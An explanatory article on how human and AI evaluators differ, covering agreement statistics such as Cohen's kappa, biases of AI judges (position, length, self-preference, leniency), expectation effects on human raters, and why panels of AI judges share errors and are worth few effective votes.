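# How human and AI evaluators differ in judgement, bias and priorities

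## What evaluators do and how their judgements are compared

An evaluator is any person or system that judges the quality, correctness or safety of a piece of work or an action. Examples include a referee of a scientific paper and a supervisor who approves a command before a computer runs it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of this work, and much of what they judge comes from other language models. The main motive is cost. *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that human grading is slow and expensive. The number of tests that researchers want to run has also grown with the pace of AI progress.

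People and models therefore often judge the same items, so their verdicts can be compared. The comparison is difficult because two evaluators can give the same verdict on most items but hardly agree on which ones are bad, and because when a person and a model disagree, the person is sometimes wrong.

### How an AI judge is set up

An AI judge is a language model that someone prompts to score, compare or approve something. The person setting it up writes a prompt containing the item, an instruction and often a list of criteria (a rubric), and chooses the form of the answer. The answer can be a score, a choice between two items or a written criticism. Scores can be pass or fail, a rating from 1 to 10, or a count of mistakes. A model that writes criticisms is called an AI reviewer.

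*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, gives the example of a customer-service agent handling a refund. An AI judge checks whether the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on the policy it had looked up. Ordinary code checks the rest, such as whether the refund went through. Whether the agent showed empathy is clearly open to interpretation. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts working separately would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict, and warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgements.

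If a question has a correct answer, the prompt can include it. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), a study at NVIDIA, gave the AI judge a question, a reference answer and the answer under test. The judge returned 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match. Because the order of the material can sway an AI judge, one of several known biases, the judge scored each answer twice with the material in a different order. The final score was the average of the two.

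More elaborate prompting does not seem to help AI judges much. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of having models score single answers, using four collections of answers that experts had already graded. The simplest method, one rubric in one prompt, reduced error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Breaking the criteria into separate judgements did consistently worse than simpler approaches. In several cases the single-rubric judge matched or beat non-expert human graders, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. Savings that large create a strong incentive to use AI judges even where experts would do better.

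### Prior, bias and noise

Suppose a judge at a village baking competition recognises a cake as the work of last year's winner and expects it to be good before tasting it. That expectation is a prior, which is what an evaluator already expects or believes before looking at an item, from training, experience or interest. Last year's winner probably has baked another good cake, and a judge who has eaten a thousand sponges will quickly notice an odd one, so a prior isn't an error in itself. A language model also has priors, which come from the text it learned from and the behaviour its developers rewarded.

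Bias is error in the same direction across many items. If a judge gives last year's winner an extra point every year, regardless of how the cake tastes, the judge's prior has become a bias. Noise is unwanted variation in verdicts on the same item, either between evaluators or from one evaluator at different times. A judge is noisy if they give a cake 8 at noon but would give the same cake 6 at four o'clock, after tasting eighteen others.

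*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, compares bias and noise, the two kinds of error, to shots at a target. Bias is a tight cluster below and to the left of the bullseye, and noise is a scatter all around it. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, so both add to total error in the same way. Noise can be large. In one study of criminal sentencing, the average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years. At an insurance company, underwriters pricing the same risks showed five times as much noise as executives expected.

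Part of this scatter comes from some judges being tougher than others, and part from the same judge varying from day to day. Often the largest part comes from judges ranking the cases differently, because each is stricter about some offences and softer about others. Leniency is therefore a bias in an individual judge, but a source of noise in a court that assigns defendants to judges at random.

Language models, as people usually run them, can give different verdicts on the same prompt, and Anthropic lists this non-determinism among the weaknesses of AI judges. Sibony and Sunstein's description of algorithms as free of noise, because the same input should give the same output, therefore doesn't apply to them. Averaging several verdicts reduces noise but leaves any shared bias in place, so it matters whether the members of a panel make their mistakes independently.

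Two judges at the fair may disagree about whether the middle of a cake is cooked. This is a difference in judgement, about what is correct, and they can settle it with a skewer. They may also agree that the sponge is perfect and the icing crooked, but rank the cake differently because one cares most about flavour and the other about looks. This is a difference in priorities, about what matters most. Neither judge has made an error, and testing the cake can't settle the disagreement.

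A model can score very well on correctness and still have different priorities from experts. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. They also report that agents don't appear to share their "taste" in problems. When asked to propose new ones, the agents dwell on details that a human might find uninteresting. This observation comes from the physicists' experience and conversations rather than a measurement, and they acknowledge that colleagues may have seen something different.

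### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare two evaluators is percent agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. Its weakness is that evaluators who pay no attention whatever will also agree fairly often. Suppose that A and B each call 90% of items acceptable, and that they agree on 86 items out of 100:

| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable | Total |
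|---|---|---|---|
| **A: acceptable** | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| **A: unacceptable** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Now replace them with two people who never look at the items and just say "acceptable" nine times in ten. Both will say "acceptable" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items, and both will say "unacceptable" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They agree 82% of the time by chance alone, so A and B have beaten pure inattention by four percentage points. Cohen's kappa expresses that gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

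kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Kappa is low here because A and B each rejected ten items but, as the table shows, only three were the same. This small overlap is a concern for anyone relying on them to catch bad work, despite their 86% agreement overall.

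Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to grasp through disagreement. A and B disagree on 14% of items where chance would give 18%, so they still have about four fifths of the disagreement expected by chance. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%, almost the same as A and B. But one calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is only 52% and kappa is 0.69, three times as high as for A and B.

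The gap between percent agreement and kappa is just as wide in real data. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers, and percent agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points on a 100-point scale for every judge. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the reference verdict 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. The gap was wider still in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compared the stage at which commercial recommendations by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed. The two sets of results agreed in 95.1% of 7,763 cases. About 96% of failures in each set fell into the first stage, so chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement, and kappa was 0.29.

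When nearly every item gets the same verdict, kappa can be low or unstable even if the evaluators agree on almost all items, because the result depends on the few exceptions. This is common in safety testing, where the right answer to a question such as "did the model refuse?" may nearly always be no. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports percent agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures. It is best to have both, along with how often each evaluator used each verdict.

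For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose one judge at the fair gives four cakes 5, 6, 8 and 9, and another gives the same cakes 6, 7, 9 and 10. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the judges never give a cake the same score. If a cake needs at least 7 to earn a rosette, the first judge awards two and the second awards three. The correlation doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated from how far each score is from that judge's own average, which stays the same when a judge adds a point to every score.

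Han and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined AI judge that scores answers 0.3 lower than people do on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores could have a correlation of 0.95 with people's scores but a kappa of only 0.45. They then tested 54 real models against three human annotators on 1,994 answers. Of these models, 36 passed a correlation threshold of 0.80, but only 27 of those also agreed with the annotators at least about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. A uniformly lenient judge, for example, still ranks answers correctly, so its leniency is a problem only when there is a pass mark.

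### Why human verdicts are a doubtful yardstick

These formulas don't show which of the two evaluators is right. Researchers usually treat one evaluator's verdict, often the human's, as correct and call it the reference label. When the human verdict is the reference, every disagreement counts as a mistake by the model. Anthropic's guide describes human grading as "gold standard" quality and recommends using it to calibrate AI judges.

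Chandra and colleagues ran into the limits of using human answers as the standard, even though their set was about as good as one could ask for. Specialists supplied the problems, often adapting them from their own recent papers. To avoid the errors an AI judge could introduce, the team had the agents give numerical answers that could be checked directly. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several problems besides the one it finally missed. When the team went back to the specialists, subtle errors turned up in the original solutions to those problems, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The one remaining failure was a puzzle whose solution, according to the team, involves some play on the terms in the prompt.

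*TheoPhysEval* gives no count of the corrected solutions, but *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for six widely used physics tests. Faculty members and graduate researchers examined 308 apparent errors by AI models and traced 194 of them to a defective question or reference solution. Another 95 were correct answers that the grading system had rejected, and only 19 were real mistakes by the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension written as P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. One question left out a convention, and its two possible readings gave energies that differ by a factor of four.

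I would not read these figures as a general error rate for human answer keys — no.

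## Readers and AI judges comparing AI-written stories

A short story has no answer key that specialists can correct, as a physics problem does, so nobody can check who is right when a reader and an AI judge disagree about one. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares how readers and AI judges evaluate AI-written stories. It focuses on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models do better at mathematics and code, and the paper tests whether they also write better fiction.

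The researchers took 20 premises, mostly from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. In one, a dragon kidnaps a maid by mistake and comes home to find its treasure sorted by origin, colour and value. For each premise, a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same company each wrote a story of about 500 words. The study compared OpenAI's GPT-5, at two settings of reasoning effort, with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which gave 60 pairs of stories. The DeepSeek comparison is the better test of reasoning because both models were built from the same base model, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o probably differ in many other ways.

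The readers were seven undergraduates in English and psychology, chosen from 70 applicants and paid $100 each. They saw each pair of stories side by side, without the models' names. They picked the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, then chose an overall favourite, and couldn't declare a tie.

The AI judge, by contrast, read one story at a time and scored it from 1 to 5 on each of the five qualities. Its prompt included several analytical personas to adopt and some older stories with their human scores. The team tried several configurations of three models (Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5). For each quality, it used the configuration that best matched human scores on a set of older stories. The correlation with those scores was 0.64. The team counted the story with the higher average across the five qualities as the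 judge's choice, rather than asking the judge for an overall favourite.

| Match | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose it | Its average lead in the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) v GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) v GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 v DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% | 0.21 |

Overall, the reasoning models got 55.2% of the readers' votes, while the judge chose them in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%). None of the three reader results differs reliably from an even split. The judge matched the majority of readers 64.9% of the time on average. On the overall favourite in the DeepSeek pairs, it matched them only 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

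### What a near-unanimous judge hides

A result of 59 out of 60 doesn't necessarily show a strong preference, because counting winners ignores the margin. The judge scored R1 only a fifth of a point higher than V3 on average, yet R1 won 19 of 20 pairs. If two stories are about equally good, a judge that adds a fifth of a point for a certain style will choose that style nearly every time. In one pair, all seven readers preferred V3's story, and one complained that R1's "takes too long to reach the prompt", but the judge chose R1's by 0.12 points.

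The result also doesn't show how much the readers differed. One chose the reasoning model in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. A developer using the judge to choose between the DeepSeek models would pick R1, against the readers' slight preference, and would not learn that preferences vary from reader to reader.

All five configurations of the judge leaned the same way, but three of them ran on the same Llama model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The reason for their preference is only partly clear. Stories with shorter sentences scored higher, especially for engagement, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. The human readers also leaned towards shorter sentences in those pairs. But R1 and V3 write sentences of almost the same length, so something else must explain the judge's preference for R1.

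The judge's earlier correlation of 0.64 with human scores gave little assurance that it could judge the newer stories well. The older stories differed greatly in quality because they included work by Reddit users and much weaker models, and a judge that reliably ranks good stories above bad ones may still be little use for choosing between two good ones.

### Whether the readers' spread is taste or noise

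Two readers picked at random had the same overall favourite 51.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The study argues that this disagreement reflects taste rather than noise, in which case the AI judge has replaced seven real preferences with one that few of the readers hold. If the disagreement is mostly noise, the judge's consistency might be an improvement.

The best evidence is that the readers had different leanings throughout. The reader at 80% chose the reasoning model's story in 48 of 60 pairs, which would happen less than twice in a million attempts if each choice were random. The written comments also suggest that readers valued different things. On a pair that split four to three, one reader liked a story for being "straightforward in depicting the stages of life", while another preferred the other story for its characterisation of a humble god.

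Like the cake judges, readers with different priorities could agree about each quality and still choose different favourites. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, call the rule that turns separate ratings into an overall verdict a preference function. The story researchers estimated a simple one for each reader, with a fixed weight for each quality. Some readers seemed to rely mainly on engagement and authenticity, and others on nearly every quality. These weights are rough, since each reader judged only 60 pairs. They may also be misleading. Kitch and Shah prove that fixed weights can make the less important of two criteria look more important when the real rule is more complicated. A reader who gives up on any boring story, however moving, has such a rule.

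Some of the other evidence for taste is weaker than the study suggests. All seven readers agreed on three of the 60 pairs, which the study takes as a sign that they could agree when the difference was clear. But seven readers choosing at random would all agree on one pair in 64, so about one unanimous pair would be expected by chance, and three isn't many more. The study also notes that most readers' overall preferences closely matched their choices on at least one quality. Random clicking wouldn't produce that pattern, but picking a favourite on a whim and then choosing it for every quality would.

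Some of the disagreement is surely noise as well, since readers with no preference still had to vote. One reader, an English major and professional reader, took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which means reading more than 500 words a minute even if answering the six questions took no time. The researchers kept this reader's votes because removing them barely changed the results. Readers did share a standard for empathy, where the average of seven votes had a reliability of 0.62, compared with 0.12 for narrative complexity. No reader judged the same pair twice, which would have tested directly for noise. Readers' different leanings are therefore probably taste, while the variation from one pair to the next could be taste or noise.

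### MT-Bench and the claim of human-level agreement

These results fit poorly with a common argument for using AI judges, that a good model agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. The argument goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a 2023 paper by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, which compared the verdicts of strong models, especially GPT-4, with human preferences between chatbot answers. The paper also reported several biases in the models' judgements. How impressive the models' agreement with people is depends on how much people agree with one another, and the story readers agreed so little that a model could easily match that level.

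*Reliability without Validity* found low kappas (agreement corrected for chance) for 21 newer judges on MT-Bench, with the best at 0.51, which makes the original 85% raw agreement look weaker. Chance probably explains only part of the gap, because 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70 if each answer wins half the time. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, so much of the remaining drop may come from judges handling ties badly.

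MT-Bench also distinguishes poorly between good and bad judges. On JudgeBench, a test whose answers are objectively right or wrong, the same 21 judges had kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so agreeing with people about which chatbot answer is nicer is evidently a different skill from recognising which one is correct.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models more directly by having twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six test sets. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one evaluator always scores higher than another. On the MT-Bench items, the panel of people had a reliability of 0.90 and the panel of models 0.63. Larger panels tend to be more reliable,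 but people were still ahead when both figures were converted to a single evaluator, at about 0.43 to 0.22. When judging how similar two sentences are, people and models were almost equally reliable. So the 2023 claim seems to hold where the text gives clear signals, but not for open-ended answers.

The grading scale also affects how closely human and model scores agree. The people and models in this experiment scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Since fractions were allowed, 3.5 out of 5 should mean the same as 7 out of 10. But agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Li and colleagues recommend 0–5. On the MT-Bench items, however, agreement was highest on 0–10, at 0.57, compared with 0.52 on 0–5 and 0.47 on 0–100. When the researchers reran two models with different amounts of randomness,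 0–100 sometimes equalled or narrowly beat 0–5. I think these results show that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable, but not that 0–5 is the right scale.

The overall figures are much higher than the MT-Bench figures partly because they combine very different items. Evaluators easily agree that a hateful sentence is more toxic than a harmless one, and enough easy comparisons like this can hide poor agreement on the harder items.

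### Position and length

Position bias is a preference for the first or second answer regardless of what it says. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that it is strongest when two answers are close in quality. The judge then has little reason to prefer either answer for its content, so the order can decide the verdict. The story judge avoided this bias by scoring each story separately.

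Researchers measure position bias by showing each pair in both orders, so a fair judge should choose the first answer half the time. In *Reliability without Validity*, the deviation from half ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, which gave one position roughly 69% of the wins. Qwen was also almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pair again in the same order. Such repeats don't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict each time.

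The direction of position bias can change from one study to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a collection of summaries, the same model favoured the second. The order affected its verdict on 329 pairs, and the second answer benefited in 273 of them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary by 794 pairs to 1, yet on MT-Bench it was only 4.1 points away from an even split. Position bias therefore depends on the task and prompt as well as the model, so there is no standard correction for a given judge. The practical remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and distrust any verdict that changes.

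Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of content, presumably because they look more thorough. It may have largely disappeared. *Reliability without Validity* cites reports from 2023 in which length explained 20% to 40% of the variation, but it found a correlation below 0.011 for every judge. That result comes from a single rubric, and the correlation doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. Length can also count against a text. The story judge tended to give the longer story in a pair lower scores for authenticity and engagement.

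### Self-preference and leniency

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. One proposed explanation is familiarity. Language models predict the next word, and text like a model's own is easier for it to predict. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges may favour such text over factually better answers. But familiarity can't explain the story results, because the reasoning model's story was harder for Llama 3.1, one of the judge's models, to predict in all 60 pairs.

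Judges may also favour their own answers because they recognise them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked each judge whether it had written each answer. It measured self-preference as a ratio, where values above 1 mean the judge favoured its own work. On coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own answers that it recognised. It was still 1.48 among the answers the judge found most predictable, where familiarity should have made little difference.

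Labels alone can have a similar effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections of equal quality. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. Without labels, the judges no longer favoured their own selections.

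Studies disagree about how strongly AI judges favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which compared answers of equal quality, found that only eight of 20 models favoured their own work, while nine marked it down and three showed no clear preference either way.

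Self-preference is hard to separate from leniency, a tendency to score everything too high. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, a study of merchant risk at the payments company Visa, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models explain why some kinds of merchant, from grocery stores to betting sites, are riskier than others. Each model then scored all five explanations ten times on a ten-point scale. Compared with the other AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own explanation 0.77 points higher, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored its own 0.31 points lower. Claude also scored GPT-5.1's explanation 0.33 points lower, so its low score for itself may reflect general strictness rather than modesty. Rankings avoid this problem because strict and lenient judges must assign the same eight places, which makes the 1.22 positions in the medical study easier to interpret.

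To compare the AI judges' leniency with people's, Wang and colleagues asked 26 payment experts to score the same explanations without knowing which model wrote them. The AI judges' scores were 0.46 points higher on average, and still 0.43 points higher when the models' names were hidden from the judges too. This gap is substantial, since the experts' average scores for the best and worst explanations were only 1.15 points apart. Nearly every AI judge scored nearly every explanation higher than the experts did, but the judges and experts largely agreed on how the explanations ranked.

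The study covers only five texts, so the exact figure could easily change with others. It also can't establish that the experts were right. Wang and colleagues checked the models' risk levels against four years of payment data and found reasonable correlations for four of the five, but such data can't show whether an explanation deserves an 8 or a 9. They attribute the leniency to scoring habits built into each model, but this describes the leniency more than it explains it, so the cause is still unknown.

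Weaker AI judges can be far more generous than humans. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, score 300 answers from the very old model GPT-2. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama's scores averaged 23 points above those of nine human annotators, and Qwen's averaged 10 points above. Llama gave the same score on all three attempts for 97.3% of answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the human ones. The human scores are a little odd, though, because the average correlation between two annotators was 0.97, far more agreement than people usually show on open-ended work.

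### How expectations affect human ratings

People also judge a model by what they are told about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people in the United States and assigned each of them one of six chatbots. Three were OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and three were Claude models of increasing ability. Before starting, each participant saw a page introducing the model, with a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of participants saw an accurate description, a third saw a description of a better model, and a third saw a description of a worse one.

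Everyone then worked with the chatbot on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to a prospective employer and inventing funny expansions for acronyms. They rated its usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5, and its intelligence from 1 to 7, before and after the tasks. GPT-5 graded the finished work.

The descriptions had a moderate effect before anyone used the chatbot. Participants who had seen the flattering description rated its usefulness at 4.21 and its intelligence at 5.46, against 3.96 and 4.79 for those who had seen the unflattering one. The effect sizes were 0.43 for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence, measured as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. For intelligence, most of the difference came from the unflattering description, since an accurate description produced a rating of 5.33, only slightly below the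 flattering one. For usefulness, the accurate description produced a rating of 4.05, between the other two.

These figures mainly show that people believed what they read, which is reasonable when they have nothing else to go on. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed after use but didn't close. They give no effect size or significance test for the remaining gap, so this finding is weaker than the one before use.

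Changes in people's ratings of the chatbot's usefulness and intelligence had little association with the quality of the finished work. The standardised effects were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, neither reliably different from zero. Changes in ratings were much more strongly associated with whether the chatbot had met expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and with growing confidence in working with it (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of the work depended on which model people actually had, and the description had no reliable effect on it.

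I think the study's title somewhat overstates this evidence. Someone who correctly expects GPT-5 to be excellent, gets excellent work from it and leaves the rating unchanged has judged it well. But the analysis looks at changes in ratings, so it counts that person as evidence that performance doesn't matter. Saying a chatbot exceeded expectations is also close to saying one's opinion of it improved, so a strong link between the two isn't surprising. The result is still a good reason to hide models' names when asking people to compare them, as the story researchers did.

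The grades for the finished work were uncertain. To check GPT-5's grading, three members of the researchers' lab rated 54 submissions for each task. The average correlation between two raters was 0.39 for the pictures, 0.28 for the messages and 0.23 for the jokes. GPT-5 also tended to grade more generously than the raters, by 0.33 points out of 5 for work done with OpenAI's models and 0.15 for work done with Claude.

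Morabito and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, since both correlations averaged 0.30. But they compared GPT-5 with the average of three raters, which is less noisy than a single rater. If a fourth person agreed with each rater as well as the raters agreed with one another, that person's correlation with the average would be about 0.50 for the pictures, 0.39 for the messages and 0.32 for the jokes. GPT-5's correlations were 0.58, 0.17 and 0.16. It therefore did better than a typical person on the pictures, where it had a target to compare with, but only about half as well on the messages and jokes. Noisy grades also make any real link between performance and ratings look smaller, although these grades were good enough to separate the stronger models from the weaker ones.

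## Panels of AI judges and panels of people labelling the same sentences

Developers who replace a single AI judge with a panel of models from different companies are relying on the models to make different mistakes. If models share most of their mistakes and people don't, a group of human reviewers offers something that a group of models can't. Researchers have used ChaosNLI, a collection of short texts with 100 human labels each, to measure how much models share mistakes and, less reliably, how much people do.

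### A hundred labels for each item

The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. An evaluator reads a context and a statement, then labels the statement definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For example, if a guitarist is playing in a band, it follows that some people are performing.

Other pairs are less clear. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five people to label this pair chose entailment and two chose neutral, so entailment became the official answer. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected labels for the pair from 100 new people, and 93 chose neutral. In another pair, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise,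 and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The 100 people split 50–50 between entailment and neutral.

ChaosNLI contains 4,645 such items. About two thirds are pairs from two older test sets, SNLI and MNLI. Nie and colleagues chose pairs whose five original labels had split three to two, so these pairs are much more contentious than ordinary sentences, which affects nearly every figure below. The rest come from AlphaNLI, where the evaluator reads the beginning and end of a very short story and picks the more likely of two explanations for what happened in between. The new majority label differed from the old official label on 32% of the MNLI pairs, 25% of the SNLI pairs and 11% of the AlphaNLI items.

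The labels came from online workers, who typically spent 10 to 13 seconds on an item. To keep out careless workers, the researchers used items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. Workers had to get five of these right to enter, and for SNLI and MNLI, 40% failed. Those who passed saw more of these items in training and throughout the job. After each miss, the screen showed the expected answer, and workers who missed too many lost access. This screening probably removed a lot of random clicking, but it also taught the remaining workers to read the items in a similar way.

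### Why juries need independence

The case for panels goes back to the jury theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, and each has the same chance of being right, better than one half. Suppose also that their votes are independent, so knowing that one voter is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Then the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows, provided it stays odd to avoid ties.

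If three voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With nine voters the figure rises to 90.1%, but it is only 70% if all nine always give the same answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes can make votes correlated even when no voter influences another. Jurors who hear the same convincing liar, share a misleading concept or sit in the same hot room will tend to make the same mistake. AI judges don't see one another's votes either, but they learn from overlapping text and answer the same prompt.

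### From correlation to effective votes

A panel's effective votes are the number of independent evaluators that would provide as much information as the panel does. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

To calculate the number for a panel, give each judge a 1 for every item where its verdict differs from the reference label and a 0 for every other item. Any two judges then have an error correlation. It is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if one judge's errors say nothing about the other's. Suppose there are k judges, their errors all have the same variance v, and every pair has the same correlation r. The sum of their errors has k variances, each equal to v, and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. Dividing by k² gives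 the variance of the average error:

variance of the average = v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For n independent judges, the variance of the average would simply be v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A panel of k judges counts as k independent votes if the judges are uncorrelated, and as one vote if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation varies between real pairs of judges, so researchers use the mean correlation for r.

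The formula describes how much an average fluctuates, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested how well correlation predicts that accuracy by having one model vote several times on the same pairs of answers. Predictions that assumed the votes were independent were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one test set and 9.3 on another, compared with 0.8 and 0.4 for predictions that allowed for correlation. The researchers estimated the correlation from the same votes, so this result checks the arithmetic but doesn't test how well the method predicts the accuracy of new juries. On the first test set, repeated votes by Alibaba's Qwen3 models had correlations of at least 0.94. At a correlation of 0.94, five votes are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes.

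### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven makers, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model labelled 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI, and the majority of the 100 human labels served as the reference. On MNLI, the mean error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

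9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 votes

More judges of the same kind would hardly help. Five already supply 1.96 votes on average, and as the number of judges, k, grows, the formula approaches 1 / r, which is about 2.6 here.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of the nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of their majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
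| Accuracy expected if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of a second crowd of 100 people | 86% | 94% | 97% |

The expected accuracy comes from a simulation in which Kohli gave nine judges the error patterns of the real ones, but made their mistakes independent apart from the effect of item difficulty. The simulated panel reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI, 22 points above the real panel. The real panel was still more accurate than its average member, which was right 67.5% of the time, so using it reduces the risk of relying on a poor judge when a developer has no labelled examples. A developer who has labelled examples would do as well or better with the best single model.

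All nine AI judges agreed on 319 MNLI sentence pairs, but they were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges' errors were independent, they would be unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. A common way to save human effort is to have people check only the items on which AI judges disagree, which would miss all 29 of these errors.

The AI judges seem to share a tendency to find contradictions too readily. On the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, the panel answered "contradiction" about half the time, although that was the reference label for only 16.5% of all pairs.

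More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. One established method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone and gives the more reliable judges more weight, scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires the reference labels, scored 72.2%. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, gained 1.4 points on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers, but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. Weighting can reduce an unreliable judge's influence, but it helps little when nearly all the judges favour the same wrong answer.

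Even independent judges' errors could be correlated, because all judges do worse on hard items. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty of this kind explains only a small part of the correlation. The shuffle doesn't account for items that are hard for models but not for people.

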